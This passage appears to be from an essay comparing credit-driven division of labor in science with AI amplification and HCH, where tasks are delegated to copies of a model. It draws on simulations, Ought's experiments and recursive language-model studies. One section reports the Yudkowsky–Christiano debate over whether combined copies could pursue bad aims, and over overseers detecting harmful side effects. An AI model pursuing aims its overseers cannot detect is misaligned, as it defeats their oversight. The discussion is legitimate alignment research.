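Competition affects who becomes a scientist, as well as what scientists choose to work on. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, simulated 100 laboratories, about half conservative and half risk-taking. A conservative project succeeds 80 percent of the time and earns one unit of credit. Risky projects earn more when they succeed, but they rarely do. In one of her settings, about a third of the risky laboratories have no chance of success, and the best succeed 18 percent of the time. In each round, the oldest laboratory in a random sample closes. The laboratory with the most credit in another sample then trains a student, who opens a new laboratory in the same style.

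Risk-taking did surprisingly well. When a risky success was worth ten units, the two styles took over the community equally often, even though the average risky laboratory earned only about 0.5 units a round, compared with 0.8 for the average conservative one. This happened because new jobs go to students from the most successful laboratories, and a few lucky or gifted risk-takers beat everybody else. More intense competition for jobs helped the risk-takers further, although the philosopher P. Kyle Stanford had suggested that such competition discourages risk.

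However, a risky success is hard to pass on. An economist's student can learn to build another model of household bargaining, but a student of Einstein can't count on repeating his discoveries. With a reward of seven units, conservative laboratories usually took over if the students of risk-takers had to start with new odds of success. Risk-taking became more common the more likely students were to inherit their teacher's success rate. O'Connor presents this difficulty as a possible cause of conservatism in science, not as evidence that it is the actual one.

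### Mavericks and followers

In 2009, Weisberg and Muldoon proposed a different source of diversity, the varied temperaments of scientists. The scientists in their model do not compete. Weisberg describes a landscape on which every spot is an approach, a precise combination of question, instruments, methods and background theory. For example, a psychologist who studies pretend play in children takes a small step on this landscape when she tests slightly older children. The height of a spot represents the importance of what the approach would reveal. The main simulations use a landscape of 10,201 spots with two hills, and the scientists start on low ground.

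Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of scientist:

- Controls ignore everyone else. They step forward, continue if the ground rises, and turn in a random direction if it falls.
- Followers look at the eight spots around them and move to one that somebody has already tried, if it is higher than their own. Otherwise they try a new spot nearby or stop.
- Mavericks also look at what others have done, but they move to spots that nobody has tried, unless their last step took them downhill.

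Followers did badly, with even 200 of them finding both hilltops in only 12 percent of runs. Ten controls found both in 95 percent of runs, though sometimes only after tens of thousands of rounds. After 1,000 rounds, 400 followers had explored 17 percent of the spots worth exploring, while 400 mavericks explored 90 percent in 200 rounds. Mavericks also helped followers by opening up new approaches for them. In a community of 400, replacing 2 percent of the followers with mavericks roughly tripled the number of approaches the community tried, and replacing 10 percent quadrupled it.

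Weisberg reports that mavericks alone usually did better than any mixture of mavericks and followers, even when each maverick's move cost ten times as much as a follower's. A mixture began to do better only when the budget was so small that it covered just 25 or so rounds for a community of mavericks. Nickelsen (2021), in *Cooperative Division of Cognitive Labour*, nevertheless draws the lesson that a mixture does best.

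Two replies in 2015 challenged these results. In *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, Johanna Thoma attributed the dominance of mavericks to implausible modeling choices. In her own model, a mixture of people who seek new ground and people who work near others does best, as long as they aren't too inflexible or too ignorant of one another's work. In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Jason McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson found that the original conclusions rested on errors. They argued that seeking novelty need not be the best strategy, and that learning from others may not help much on more complicated landscapes.

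A different kind of simulation gives some support to Thoma's mixture. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (Devezer, Nardin and colleagues, 2018) simulates scientists searching 14 statistical models for the one that generated their data. Researchers who ignored the current consensus sped up the discovery of the true model, while a varied community struck the best balance between finding it early, staying with it and producing reproducible results.

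All of this makes it plausible that a community needs some people who dislike following others, but how many depends on the landscape, and nobody knows what a real one looks like. The simulations also overstate the value of mavericks, because a simulated scientist learns what an approach is worth as soon as they try it, while a real one may spend ten years finding out that it was worth nothing.

### Who hears what

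For much of the 20th century, doctors disagreed about whether excess acid or bacteria caused stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study by Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers gave up on the bacterial explanation. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s and were right. The philosopher Kevin Zollman uses this history in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) to argue that sharing results too widely can lead a scientific community to abandon a correct theory.

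Zollman's scientists face a "bandit problem". *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) uses a version in which treatment A works half the time and treatment B slightly more often. Each scientist tries whichever treatment currently looks better, then updates her beliefs on her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. Suppose B works 51 percent of the time, and a doctor has seen it succeed three times and fail twice. She rates it at 60 percent, against 50 for A, so she tries it on ten patients. Only three recover. A result that bad or worse happens about 16 percent of the time. Her record for B is now six successes in 15, or 40 percent, so she goes back to A and learns nothing more about B.

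If ten doctors with similar beliefs share all their results, one unlucky batch can send most of them back to A, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. If the doctors form a ring and each hears only from two neighbors, somebody on the far side probably keeps testing B. Weisberg reports that in Zollman's simulations of ten scientists, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement, the ring reached the truth more often than the fully connected community. When the fully connected community did succeed, it was about five times faster.

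The ring works because it produces transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for scientists to test the rival approaches and then gives way to consensus. Zollman found that stubbornness also produces it. Scientists who start with extreme beliefs keep testing their favorite approach after a few bad results, even if everyone sees all the results. But when he combined stubborn scientists with poor communication, they disagreed indefinitely and failed to settle on the truth.

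The benefit of the ring is also narrow. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, reruns the simulations with different parameter values and finds that limited communication helps only when the problem is hard, because there are few scientists, each gathers little data, or the two treatments are almost equally good. With easier problems, nearly every community finds the truth, and one that shares everything finds it sooner. To use Zollman's result, a funder would have to know beforehand that a question was hard in this way.

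Social pressure gives a second reason to worry about close contact. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis required student doctors at a Vienna clinic to wash their hands, and deaths from childbed fever plummeted, but other doctors refused to copy him. Weatherall and O'Connor add a wish to conform to the bandit problem. A scientist values treatment A at

$$u^A = k(a - b) + E_A$$

where $E_A$ is the success rate that she expects, $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of her neighbors using A and B, and $k$ is the strength of her wish to conform. She values B in the same way, with $a$ and $b$ swapped.

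If $k$ is 0.01 and all of a doctor's neighbors use A, a doctor with two neighbors switches to B once she expects it to work better by more than 4 percentage points, while a doctor with nine needs more than 18. Hand washing raised survival at the clinic by about 7 points, from 90 to 97 percent, so the first doctor would adopt it and the second would not, although both believe it works. They would make the same choice if conformity depended on the share of neighbors using a treatment instead of the number. Weatherall and O'Connor also tried that version and got essentially the same overall results. In both versions, conformity generally made the community less likely to agree on the truth, and with some networks it left two camps permanently divided.

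Open communication can also change who is willing to work on a problem. Bergstrom and colleagues imagine two microbiologists, Daniela and the less well-equipped Elton, who want to know how a bacterium spread from songbirds to ducks. The work has two stages, and the second is expensive to enter. If they can publish the first stage separately, both race to finish it, and then Elton drops out because the second stage alone isn't worth it to him. If only the complete answer earns credit, both stay to the end. Bergstrom and colleagues calculate that society benefits more in the second case (55.3 units against 51.0), even though the microbiologists share less.

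### Photosynthesis and protein structures

None of these simulations can show what motivated real scientists. Nickelsen looked for the division of cognitive labor in the history of photosynthesis research and found it, but it arose for different reasons than Kitcher proposed. She also doubts his motivating case, arguing that James Watson and Francis Crick built models of DNA because neither had the skills for crystallography, not as a bet against the crowd.

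Between 1843 and 1918, German chemists proposed at least six different accounts of how plants turn carbon dioxide into sugar. They had too little evidence to tell which account was inferior, so nobody chose it in the hope of a larger reward. Most of them were busy with other work. Adolf von Baeyer, for example, suggested in passing that plants might use one of the reactions he was studying, and never returned to the subject. Later chemists recombined pieces of earlier proposals. Georg Bredig correctly proposed that the process splits water, but almost everybody ignored the idea, so having the right approach available was not enough to get it pursued.

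By the middle of the 20th century, about 100 people worldwide studied photosynthesis. They came from different disciplines and brought their old tools. The biochemist Robin Hill moved from blood pigments to plant pigments, the physicist James Franck applied quantum physics, and Robert Emerson measured how efficiently algae use light. They shared data before publishing it because the problem was too complicated for any of them alone. Around 1960, several groups found evidence that photosynthesis uses two separate light reactions, and the field accepted this surprising result almost immediately because such different methods agreed. But cooperation had limits, and Emerson and others fought a long and bitter dispute with the German physiologist Otto Warburg over how efficient photosynthesis is.

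This community pursued rival answers, but Hill, Franck and Emerson mostly worked on different aspects of one process. Their projects were more like parts of a divided question, although no one had divided it for them. Nickelsen's case is therefore good evidence that training and curiosity can lead researchers to cover a large problem without a planner. It is weaker evidence about whether a community will support an approach that everybody thinks is worse, which was Kitcher's original puzzle. The case also covers only one small field.

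*Race to the Bottom* (2025), by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, offers larger-scale evidence of how races affect the work itself. It uses the Protein Data Bank, which records objective measures of quality for each protein structure. Structures that looked more important beforehand attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and less accurately. The pattern was weaker among researchers whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that the race itself caused much of the haste. These teams competed to solve the same structures, often by the same kind of method, so the study doesn't test whether credit spreads people over rival approaches. It does show that competition can make scientists' work worse, an effect that Kitcher's model leaves out.

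### What defenders of credit can answer

Defenders of credit can accept much of this and keep the core of Kitcher's argument, which needed to show only that ambitious scientists can do better than a community in which everyone follows the evidence. Even the misinformed egoists who split 19 to 1 are likelier to find the structure than 20 chemists who all use X-rays. Muldoon and Weisberg direct their sharpest criticism at Strevens's stronger claim that the priority rule brings scientists close to the best distribution. They agree with Kitcher that self-interest can help a community spread its work across approaches.

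The other explanations also leave something for credit to explain. Simulated mavericks avoid other people's approaches because they are programmed to, but a real maverick gives up her colleagues' techniques, equipment and advice, and she needs a reason to do so. The hope of a great discovery is an obvious candidate. O'Connor's results also suggest a role for credit, since larger rewards for risky successes would both encourage scientists to take risks and help risk-taking laboratories multiply. She warns, however, that it is hard to identify which work was risky.

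Institutions also depend on ambition. A laboratory head moves her group to another approach because the move improves its chance of the prize, and a funder attracts people to a neglected method because they want careers. Even Nickelsen's chemists, who spent so little time on photosynthesis, could hope for a reward if their suggestion proved right. Kitcher thought that institutions might use scientists' personal weaknesses for the good of the community, so he and his critics disagree less about whether institutions matter than about how much institutions have to know and do.

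Strevens's point about herding is harder to answer. Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognize the right answer once somebody finds it. This is reasonable for the structure of a molecule, where a scientist who uses an unpopular method can still win credit if it works. In a field without a clear test of success, the people who award credit may be the same people who prefer the popular approach, and they may not recognize a success achieved another way. A larger prize wouldn't tempt an ambitious scientist who expects the judges to withhold it. She would need judges who don't share that preference, and ambition alone gives the scientists who do share it no reason to appoint them.

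## The case for assigned subtasks: how amplification divides work

In amplification, the person at the top of the tree decides which questions the copies work on, and each copy answers the question it receives. Because work is assigned and there is no prize, nobody has to draw workers away from a crowded method, please judges, or worry that a committee will overlook an unpopular success. The scheme depends instead on the person asking good questions and the copies answering them honestly.

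### Kitcher's molecule inside a tree

Suppose the question at the top is Kitcher's: what is the structure of the very important molecule? An agent who simply hands that question to 20 copies will probably get 20 X-ray chemists, since every copy can see that X-rays look best. A more careful agent begins with questions about the search itself:

1. The agent asks one copy which methods could reveal the structure. The copy lists X-ray photographs and model building.
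2. The agent puts that list into a question for a second copy: how likely is each method to work, and how much do extra workers help? The copy replies with Kitcher's figures, ceilings of 60 and 30 percent and a $k$ of 0.2.
3. A third copy gets only those figures and works out that 12 of 20 workers should use X-rays and 8 should build models.
4. The agent sends out 20 more questions. Twelve ask what the photographs rule out, and eight ask for a model that fits the known chemistry. Each copy can divide its own piece further.
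5. The copies send back a structure, or a report that they got nowhere, and the agent puts together an answer.

The model builders don't need to know that anybody is using X-rays. If the copies' attempts are as independent as the chemists' were, the tree does as well as a director with an obedient workforce, and slightly better than the egoists competing for a prize.

The agent can also send out copies one at a time, always to the method that currently looks more likely to be sound, and stop when one succeeds. The first four copies use X-rays. If they all fail, the chance that the X-ray method is sound drops from 60 to 40 percent and the chance that model building is sound rises from 30 to 45 percent, so the fifth copy builds models. If the search reaches twenty copies, 12 will have used X-rays and 8 will have built models, which is Kitcher's optimum. On average, the search takes only about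 10 copies.

A single agent who follows the evidence therefore spreads the work out across approaches, but a crowd of chemists who do the same does not, because they all choose before anyone's attempt has failed. Making 20 attempts in a row takes 20 times as long as making them all at once, but this delay is less of a problem for copies that think very fast than for chemists.

### What the model learns from a round

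So far this is ordinary delegation, but amplification adds training. While the person at the top works, the developers record the question, each subquestion and its answer, and the final answer. They use these transcripts to train a second model, H′, to predict what the person would ask next and how the person would combine the replies. H′ then takes over the person's role and, with help from copies of the main model X, answers far more questions than the person has time for. The developers train X on the results.

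X is trained only on the original question and the final answer, so it learns the molecule's structure but not that 12 copies tried one method and 8 another. Christiano and colleagues expect the finished model to solve problems in its own way, perhaps with rules of thumb that treat a problem as a whole. They count this as an advantage, because solving the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient. But if X has learned from several molecules that model building works, it might go straight to model building for the next one, even if only X-rays could solve it. The agent at the top would have to ask for the survey of methods again.

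A round of amplification can help even if it divides the work poorly. If ten copies of X together do only 10 percent better than one, X can still learn from them, and the next round starts from a slightly better X.

The person at the top also supplies value judgments, which no division of labor can provide. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. The copies compare the designs' usefulness and cost and look for risks, but somebody must then decide how much money the convenience is worth. Unlike the structure of the molecule, which is the same whatever anybody wants, the better transit system depends on such judgments. X is supposed to learn them from the way the person combines the answers.

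### Why the copies need no bribe

Kitcher's account needs a prize because a chemist who builds models gives up her own best chance of being right. In amplification, a copy assigned the question about models makes no such sacrifice, because it has been trained only to answer what it is asked. This removes the mismatch that puzzled Kitcher, between what suits each worker and what suits the community.

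Assigning subtasks avoids several of the complications that critics raised against credit. The agent can choose any split without anyone adjusting the prizes. Viola's crystallographer needed weeks to retrain, while every copy already has whatever skills the model has. A copy loses no reputation by reporting a failure, so the agent can learn quickly that a method isn't working. Hill and Stein found structural biologists rushing out careless results before their rivals could publish, but a copy has no reason to do this.

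All this assumes that the copies share the goal of the person at the top. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, objected in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning, because the whole might do things that no part understands. Christiano replied that bad aims come from particular pressures in training, such as rewarding a system for whatever wins approval. So he would begin with weak agents free of such pressures, combine them without introducing any, and repeat.

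Yudkowsky granted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, and said this was why the idea excited him. Christiano thinks exact imitation is implausible and doesn't rely on it. He hopes instead that a stronger overseer, with some insight into how a weaker agent thinks, could detect bad side effects of the agent's actions. People disagree about whether a shared goal is enough, even if the copies have one.

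### Whether the branches can talk

In the version of HCH described so far, which people call weak HCH, messages run only up and down the tree. Suppose an X-ray copy discovers that the photographs rule out a single strand. The model builders could use this result, but they can't learn of it unless the copy's answer reaches the top and the agent there sends out new questions. This keeps X-ray work and model building further apart than they were in the real search for DNA's structure.

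Strong HCH lets the copies talk to one another directly and read and write in a shared memory. The model builders could then look up what the photographs rule out, and the copies would not each have to prove the same lemma. A copy could see that 15 others were already working on X-rays and choose to build models instead, without waiting for the agent at the top to notice. Knowledge could also build up over many short working days, which matters for anything a person can't learn in one sitting.

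The shared memory has the same drawback for exploring rival approaches as full sharing among Zollman's doctors. In strong HCH, an early failure with models could discourage every copy from using them, while in weak HCH the eight model builders would never hear of it. An agent who wants both independent exploration and shared knowledge could keep the branches apart until each method has had a fair trial, and then let them share.

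Neither version can go beyond what the person could reach with enough time. Christiano accepted this limit in his exchange with Yudkowsky, but he doesn't see it as a strong objection because he expects people to arrive at good enough answers eventually. If he is right, the tree will in time consider every method that the person would have considered. It could consider a method that the person would never think of only if the model brings knowledge that the person lacks.

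### Corrections inside the tree

Delegation multiplies mistakes when the parts must all be right, and every further level makes things worse. Defenders of amplification have several repairs.

The simplest approach is to ask a question in more than one way. Besides asking which methods could reveal the molecule's structure, the agent can ask how chemists worked out similar molecules, or what someone who distrusted X-rays would do. Different wordings will probably produce different lists, which the agent can merge.

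The 2018 experiments include a small contest of this kind. To find the shortest route between two points in a network, Christiano and colleagues' hand-written program queries X for the best first step. It gets a second candidate by querying X again or picking a neighboring point at random. The program checks that both candidates are neighbors, queries X for each one's distance from the destination, and keeps the closer one. If X's answers are inconsistent, the program returns a question mark instead of a guess. The random candidate, which a person had to think of including, gives X a chance to find a better route when it has settled on a poor one.

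Christiano's reliability amplification, which he proposed in 2016 as a companion to the step that makes the model more capable, compares independent attempts. Three copies discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and each votes for every proposal it approves of. If each copy goes wrong 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more go wrong together only about 0.03 percent of the time. More often, one copy goes wrong and two are sound, and the result depends on whether the sound copies can tell which proposal is bad. If they always can, the failure rate drops to about 0.03 percent, but if they have to pick a proposal at random, it stays at 1 percent.

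Ordinary fault-tolerant computing is easier because all the working computers agree on a calculation's one right answer. Christiano pointed out that a decision may have 99 good answers and one bad one. If three copies choose three different answers, a majority vote can't identify a bad one. Long plans are harder still, because copies with different plans must first agree on one that any of them could carry on, and the discussion takes time they could have spent on the problem.

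Voting fails when the copies share a blind spot. If each copy has a 70 percent chance of giving the wrong answer to some question, a majority of three is wrong 78 percent of the time. Voting is also a bad way to choose a research method. If the agent asks 20 copies which single method is best, they will all vote for X-rays, and the agent will lose the diversity it wanted. The agent should use votes for questions with a settled answer, such as whether a photograph rules out a certain angle, and divide the copies among different approaches for other questions.

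The agent can also ask a copy what is wrong with this structure, or with this way of dividing the problem. The copy has no reason to defend the work it criticizes. Some researchers go further and train AI systems to debate each other.

### Trials with programs and people

Yudkowsky doubted that short-lived workers could ever reach ideas that none of them had time to understand. Christiano answered that the obvious way to settle this was to find simple tasks where their intuitions differed and run the experiment.

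In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested whether the training loop works at all without an outside score to guide it. They trained X on five kinds of puzzle, starting at size 8 and increasing the size by one whenever X reached 85 percent accuracy, up to size 64. Besides finding distances in a network, X had to apply a shuffle of 64 items up to 64 times and sum a function over every input that matched a pattern. X learned all five nearly as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, although amplification took about twice as much computing per question.

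Amplification needed much less expert help than learning from correct answers, because dividing a question is a much simpler skill than answering it. The program that divided the questions had to step in only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the puzzle, while the model that learned from correct answers needed tens of millions of them. Accuracy fell a little with each level of depth, since a group can only answer a question correctly if X gets several smaller ones right.

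In autumn 2018, Ought tested people in a relay in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical programming problems, each spending ten minutes on a problem before handing their notes and code to someone who had never seen it. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. Some spent their whole ten minutes reading what others had tried. The longest chain had 41 people, and a bug in one line of code was still there at the end. The volunteers were new to this way of working and most problems got little time, so the result is weak evidence about what practiced teams could do. They also worked in a chain rather than a tree and read one another's notes.

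In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) split the checking of an argument into separate steps. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. At least four judges, who hadn't read the review, rated each step without seeing the others. A claim passed only if all its steps did.

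Ought analyzed 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. When judges checked the two-level arguments one step at a time, they accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones, which is 69 percent correct. With one-level arguments they got 65 percent, too small a difference to mean much. Ought picked the rule for combining the judges' ratings after seeing the results. Two other rules for the two-level arguments gave 59 and 55 percent, compared with 51 percent for rejecting every claim.

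One mistake involved the false claim that a film features high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which suggests teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence for this was scattered through the review, and the second expert couldn't fit it into a short quotation. Under one of the rules, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases they overlooked missing evidence. A person who sees one step can often tell that it is wrong, but it is much harder to notice that something is missing.

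### Language models that divide their own work

Early language models did better when they worked step by step, but their errors accumulated. EleutherAI, a research group, gave GPT-3 nested arithmetic problems. At the lowest depth of nesting, it solved 66 percent of them step by step and 15 percent in one go. At the third depth, it solved 17 percent step by step and under 2 percent in one go.

Reliability amplification now has an impressive demonstration. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one, and 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves. The best models had previously failed beyond five or six disks. MAKER assigns each move to separate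 agents, which get only the information they need for that move. Copies keep proposing moves until one proposal is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each copy is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong move, the right one wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If a copy gets each move right 99 percent of the time, using one copy per move would almost certainly produce an error within the first thousand moves. If an answer is accepted only once it leads by three votes, the chance of finishing all the moves without an error is about 34 percent, and with a lead of four it is 99 percent. The formula assumes that errors are independent, so Meyerson and colleagues also throw away badly formatted answers, which tend to come from copies that are making other mistakes too. Small, cheap models were good enough for the task.

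This largely answers the worry that errors must build up in a deep tree until it fails, at least when each step has one right answer. Voting is also easiest in that case, because the copies that make no mistake all propose the same move. The puzzle allows no rival approaches, and Meyerson and colleagues fixed the division into steps beforehand. They call it an open question how to find good divisions automatically.

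The isolation of the copies, which cost Ought's judges so much, can be an advantage in itself. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained two small models on the same worked examples of nested arithmetic with single-digit answers. One model read everything that came before each step. The other opened a fresh context for each subproblem and passed only the answer back. Both were nearly perfect on problems like those in training. On longer ones they came apart:

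| Length of the worked solution, compared with the training limit | Accuracy with isolated subproblems | Accuracy with everything visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Guessing a digit would be right about 10 percent of the time. The model that could see everything had learned shortcuts. For example, if an inner result happens to equal the final answer in the training problems, a model can copy it instead of calculating. Yang and colleagues state the property that prevents this as follows. Let $\Pi(x)$ be the part of the text $x$ that belongs to the current subproblem. A rule $p$ is invariant if

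$$\Pi(x) = \Pi(x') \;\Rightarrow\; p(x) = p(x')$$

so that the same subproblem always gets the same answer, whatever surrounds it. A model that sees only $\Pi(x)$ has this property automatically. Yang and colleagues also prove that if a model that sees everything finds a rule simpler than any that uses the subproblem alone, that rule must give a wrong answer to some subproblem from its training when the subproblem appears by itself.

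The result supports the case for weak HCH, because a shared memory would bring the distracting text back. It holds only if the right answer depends on nothing outside the subproblem. This is true of arithmetic, but it wasn't true of the "slumming brats". A chemist's question about why metals gain weight when heated may also look different to somebody who has heard of oxygen. The guarantee also covers only subproblems that appeared in training.

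These experiments leave open who divides the task. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) have the model do it. The model gets a long text as an object in a programming environment instead of reading it directly. It writes code that splits the text, and calls itself or a smaller model on the pieces. This is close to the tree Ought described, with code in place of the person. On a task that requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 58 with one level of calls to a smaller model, 65.5 with two levels, and 76 with three.

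More levels didn't always help. On a related task, a weaker model, Qwen3-Coder, scored 48 with one level of calls and 26 with two, because it often made errors in its code and so did the copies it called. Zhang and colleagues also found that the first division a model tried strongly affected its final performance, although models often recovered from a bad one. Including an example of a good division in the instructions improved the first attempt, even if the example came from an unrelated task.

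A test on long reasoning problems with many connected parts shows how much the division matters. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 working alone, GPT-5.2 dividing the problems in its own way, and GPT-5.2 with hints on how to divide them:

| Problems solved | All subjects | Mathematics | Computer science | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 38.7% | 26.0% | 40.4% | 36.6% |
| Its own division | 50.6% | 5.6% | 11.0% | 93.0% |
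| Division with hints | 65.6% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 99.0% |

In chess the model hardly needed the hints. In mathematics and computer science, it did far worse when it divided the problems its own way than when it worked alone, but with the hints it did slightly better than working alone. The hints came from people who already knew how the problems fitted together, and nobody knew that about the very important molecule until somebody had found its structure.

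## The case against delegation without credit

The hints that helped GPT-5.2 divide problems came from people who already knew the right division. In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that people usually don't know how to divide a problem well, and that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen employees has seen the results. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. Its defenders say that the copies, unlike real bureaucrats, all want to help. Wentworth replied that most real bureaucrats also want to help, but their organizations still work badly.

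Wentworth thinks they lack coordination. In *Coordination as a Scarce Resource*, an earlier essay, he describes a car dealership whose marketing staff advertise particular cars without telling the salespeople, who are then confused when customers call about them. When the US invaded Grenada in the 1980s, the army and the marines had incompatible radios, so an army officer who wanted to reach the marines had to find a pay phone. Nobody in these stories is hiding anything from a rival. He adds that managers, entrepreneurs and investment bankers earn a lot for connecting other people, which he takes as a sign that coordination is scarce. This is weaker evidence, since their high pay may have other causes, such as access to money.

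In *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems*, Wentworth guesses that most coordination failures would disappear if the right two or three people talked in a room for a day. They would usually be glad to, but nobody knows who they are. A reader objected that the information is often missing because people have conflicting goals or don't trust each other. Wentworth answered that all these problems grow as people deal with more others and know each of them less well. Weak HCH seems badly suited to solving such problems, because copies in different branches can't talk to each other at all.

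Wentworth's other examples involve splitting a problem between people who each know half of what matters. A business owner who knows no law and a lawyer who doesn't know the business will usually write a worse contract than an owner who knows both. Another commenter, who had worked on hardware teams, said that ten people can design a better device than one, but only if they constantly explain things to each other. The best fix for a laser problem is sometimes a different algorithm, which someone who sees only the laser won't find.

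Wentworth accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide some problems well. But amplification has to divide nearly every hard problem and then divide the pieces, and he thinks a single piece that people can't divide may make the whole answer unreliable. Some companies achieve more than any one person could, but this doesn't refute his argument, because some of their employees may understand most of the problem.

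Wentworth also pointed to Ought's relay, in which programmers passed unfinished problems along every ten minutes and mostly failed to solve them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who is more hopeful about delegation, had predicted that result too, but would have expected them to do better with 30 minutes per person. Shah also noted that developers can work out an elaborate set of working rules once and give it to every copy of a model, whereas a human organization has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this difference and said people should test it.

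### Would copies with one goal escape?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI safety, doubts that HCH would work, but he has also doubted that human organizations are evidence against it. Copies of one person share the same values, unlike employees. The copies' labor is also nearly free, so the tree can use far more of it for coordination than a company could.

Wentworth thought shared values would make little difference in practice. He took the point about labor more seriously, but noted that few organizations spend most of their budget on coordinators, as they presumably would if hiring more kept helping. He conceded, however, that managers may hire too few coordinators because they don't want rivals for influence.

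Dai said that economic theories of why firms exist and why markets waste resources all assume that people have different interests. Without that assumption, it would be hard to explain why monopolies do harm, or why large firms exist when everyone could work as an independent contractor. A tree of copies with one goal should therefore avoid most of the waste that economists describe.

Wentworth had read some of the same research and concluded that the main difficulty is working out who contributed what. Economists usually treat credit as a way to motivate people, which a group with one goal doesn't need, but credit and prices also carry information. If steel becomes expensive, a builder learns that other people have urgent uses for it, and a builder who cares only about the common good needs to know this as much as a selfish one does. Wentworth suspected that in real groups this information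 matters at least as much as the motivation. He thought economic theory had a gap, because economists used conflicting goals to explain prices that would be useful without them.

Dai asked how anyone could know this from human groups, where everybody has a reason to claim too much credit. He asked Wentworth to cite any theory predicting that assigning credit would still be hard without that temptation. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly weren't competing for credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. People also tend to play down evidence against their own answers without meaning to, and copies of people would do the same. Wentworth's memories of a few startups are weak evidence, but they are relevant to Dai's question.

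Another participant gave two examples of prices among people who trusted one another. Early in the pandemic, his housemates spent hours each week negotiating which risks each could take. They then agreed that everyone could do as they liked, estimate the risk in "microcovids" (one-in-a-million chances of catching the disease), and pay the house a dollar for each. Although the housemates trusted one another to report honestly, the price still saved them most of the negotiating. His colleagues also sometimes named a price for staying late or moving a desk. When the price was surprisingly high, the person asking learned of a drawback they hadn't thought of.

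Dai agreed that prices can work this way. He added that people with different interests exaggerate, so some trades that would benefit both sides never happen. Working out someone else's costs takes a lot of labor, but the tree has plenty of it. He still wondered why a shared goal and free labor wouldn't be enough.

One possible answer is that the tree has unlimited labor but its members have very little attention. In Ought's version, the person at the top thinks for 15 minutes. A thousand copies can each write a careful report on how promising a subquestion is, but the person at the top can't read them all. Other copies have to condense the reports, and the person may need only a single number from each, such as a price.

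### Prices that inform without motivating

Economists had studied groups with one goal. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but may have different information. Dai was therefore wrong that the theories all assume different interests, and the gap Wentworth saw is smaller than he thought. But team theory supports Dai on motivation. Groves wrote in 1973 that a standard team has no incentive problem because it has no conflict of interest, and Pratt and Zeckhauser say that team members have an automatic incentive to cooperate.

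Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, studied what prices can do for such a team. Several enterprises need a scarce resource, a resource manager divides it among them, and everyone wants the largest total output. In the simplest version, enterprise $i$ produces

$$f_i = 2a_iL_i + 2b_iK_i - L_i^2 - K_i^2 - 2qL_iK_i$$

where $K_i$ is its share of the resource and $L_i$ is a decision its own manager makes, such as which technique to use. Only that manager observes the local conditions $a_i$ and $b_i$, and $q$ measures how much the resource and the technique affect each other's usefulness. The model measures conditions from their averages, so they can be negative.

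The resource manager announces a price that depends on the supply, and each enterprise answers with the amount it would buy. From this answer the manager can work out $b_i - qa_i$, but not $a_i$ or $b_i$ separately. Groves and Radner prove that the team still does as well as it would if every enterprise sent the manager a full report. It does slightly worse than a team in which everybody knows everything, but the relative loss approaches zero as the number of enterprises grows. If $q^2$ is 0.5, the price and demand messages achieve at least 91 percent of the possible benefit of communication if there are ten enterprises, and at least 99 percent if there are 100.

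These prices don't motivate anyone. The managers don't even maximize their profits at the announced price, and Groves and Radner compare the managers to computers that an engineer programs for the good of the whole system. An agent dividing computing time among copies is in nearly the same position, which supports Wentworth's point that prices can inform a group whose members already want the same thing. But the model assumes that each manager knows how useful more of the resource would be. A copy looking for the structure of a molecule often can't know whether another hour would help until the search is over.

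### Finding out who helped

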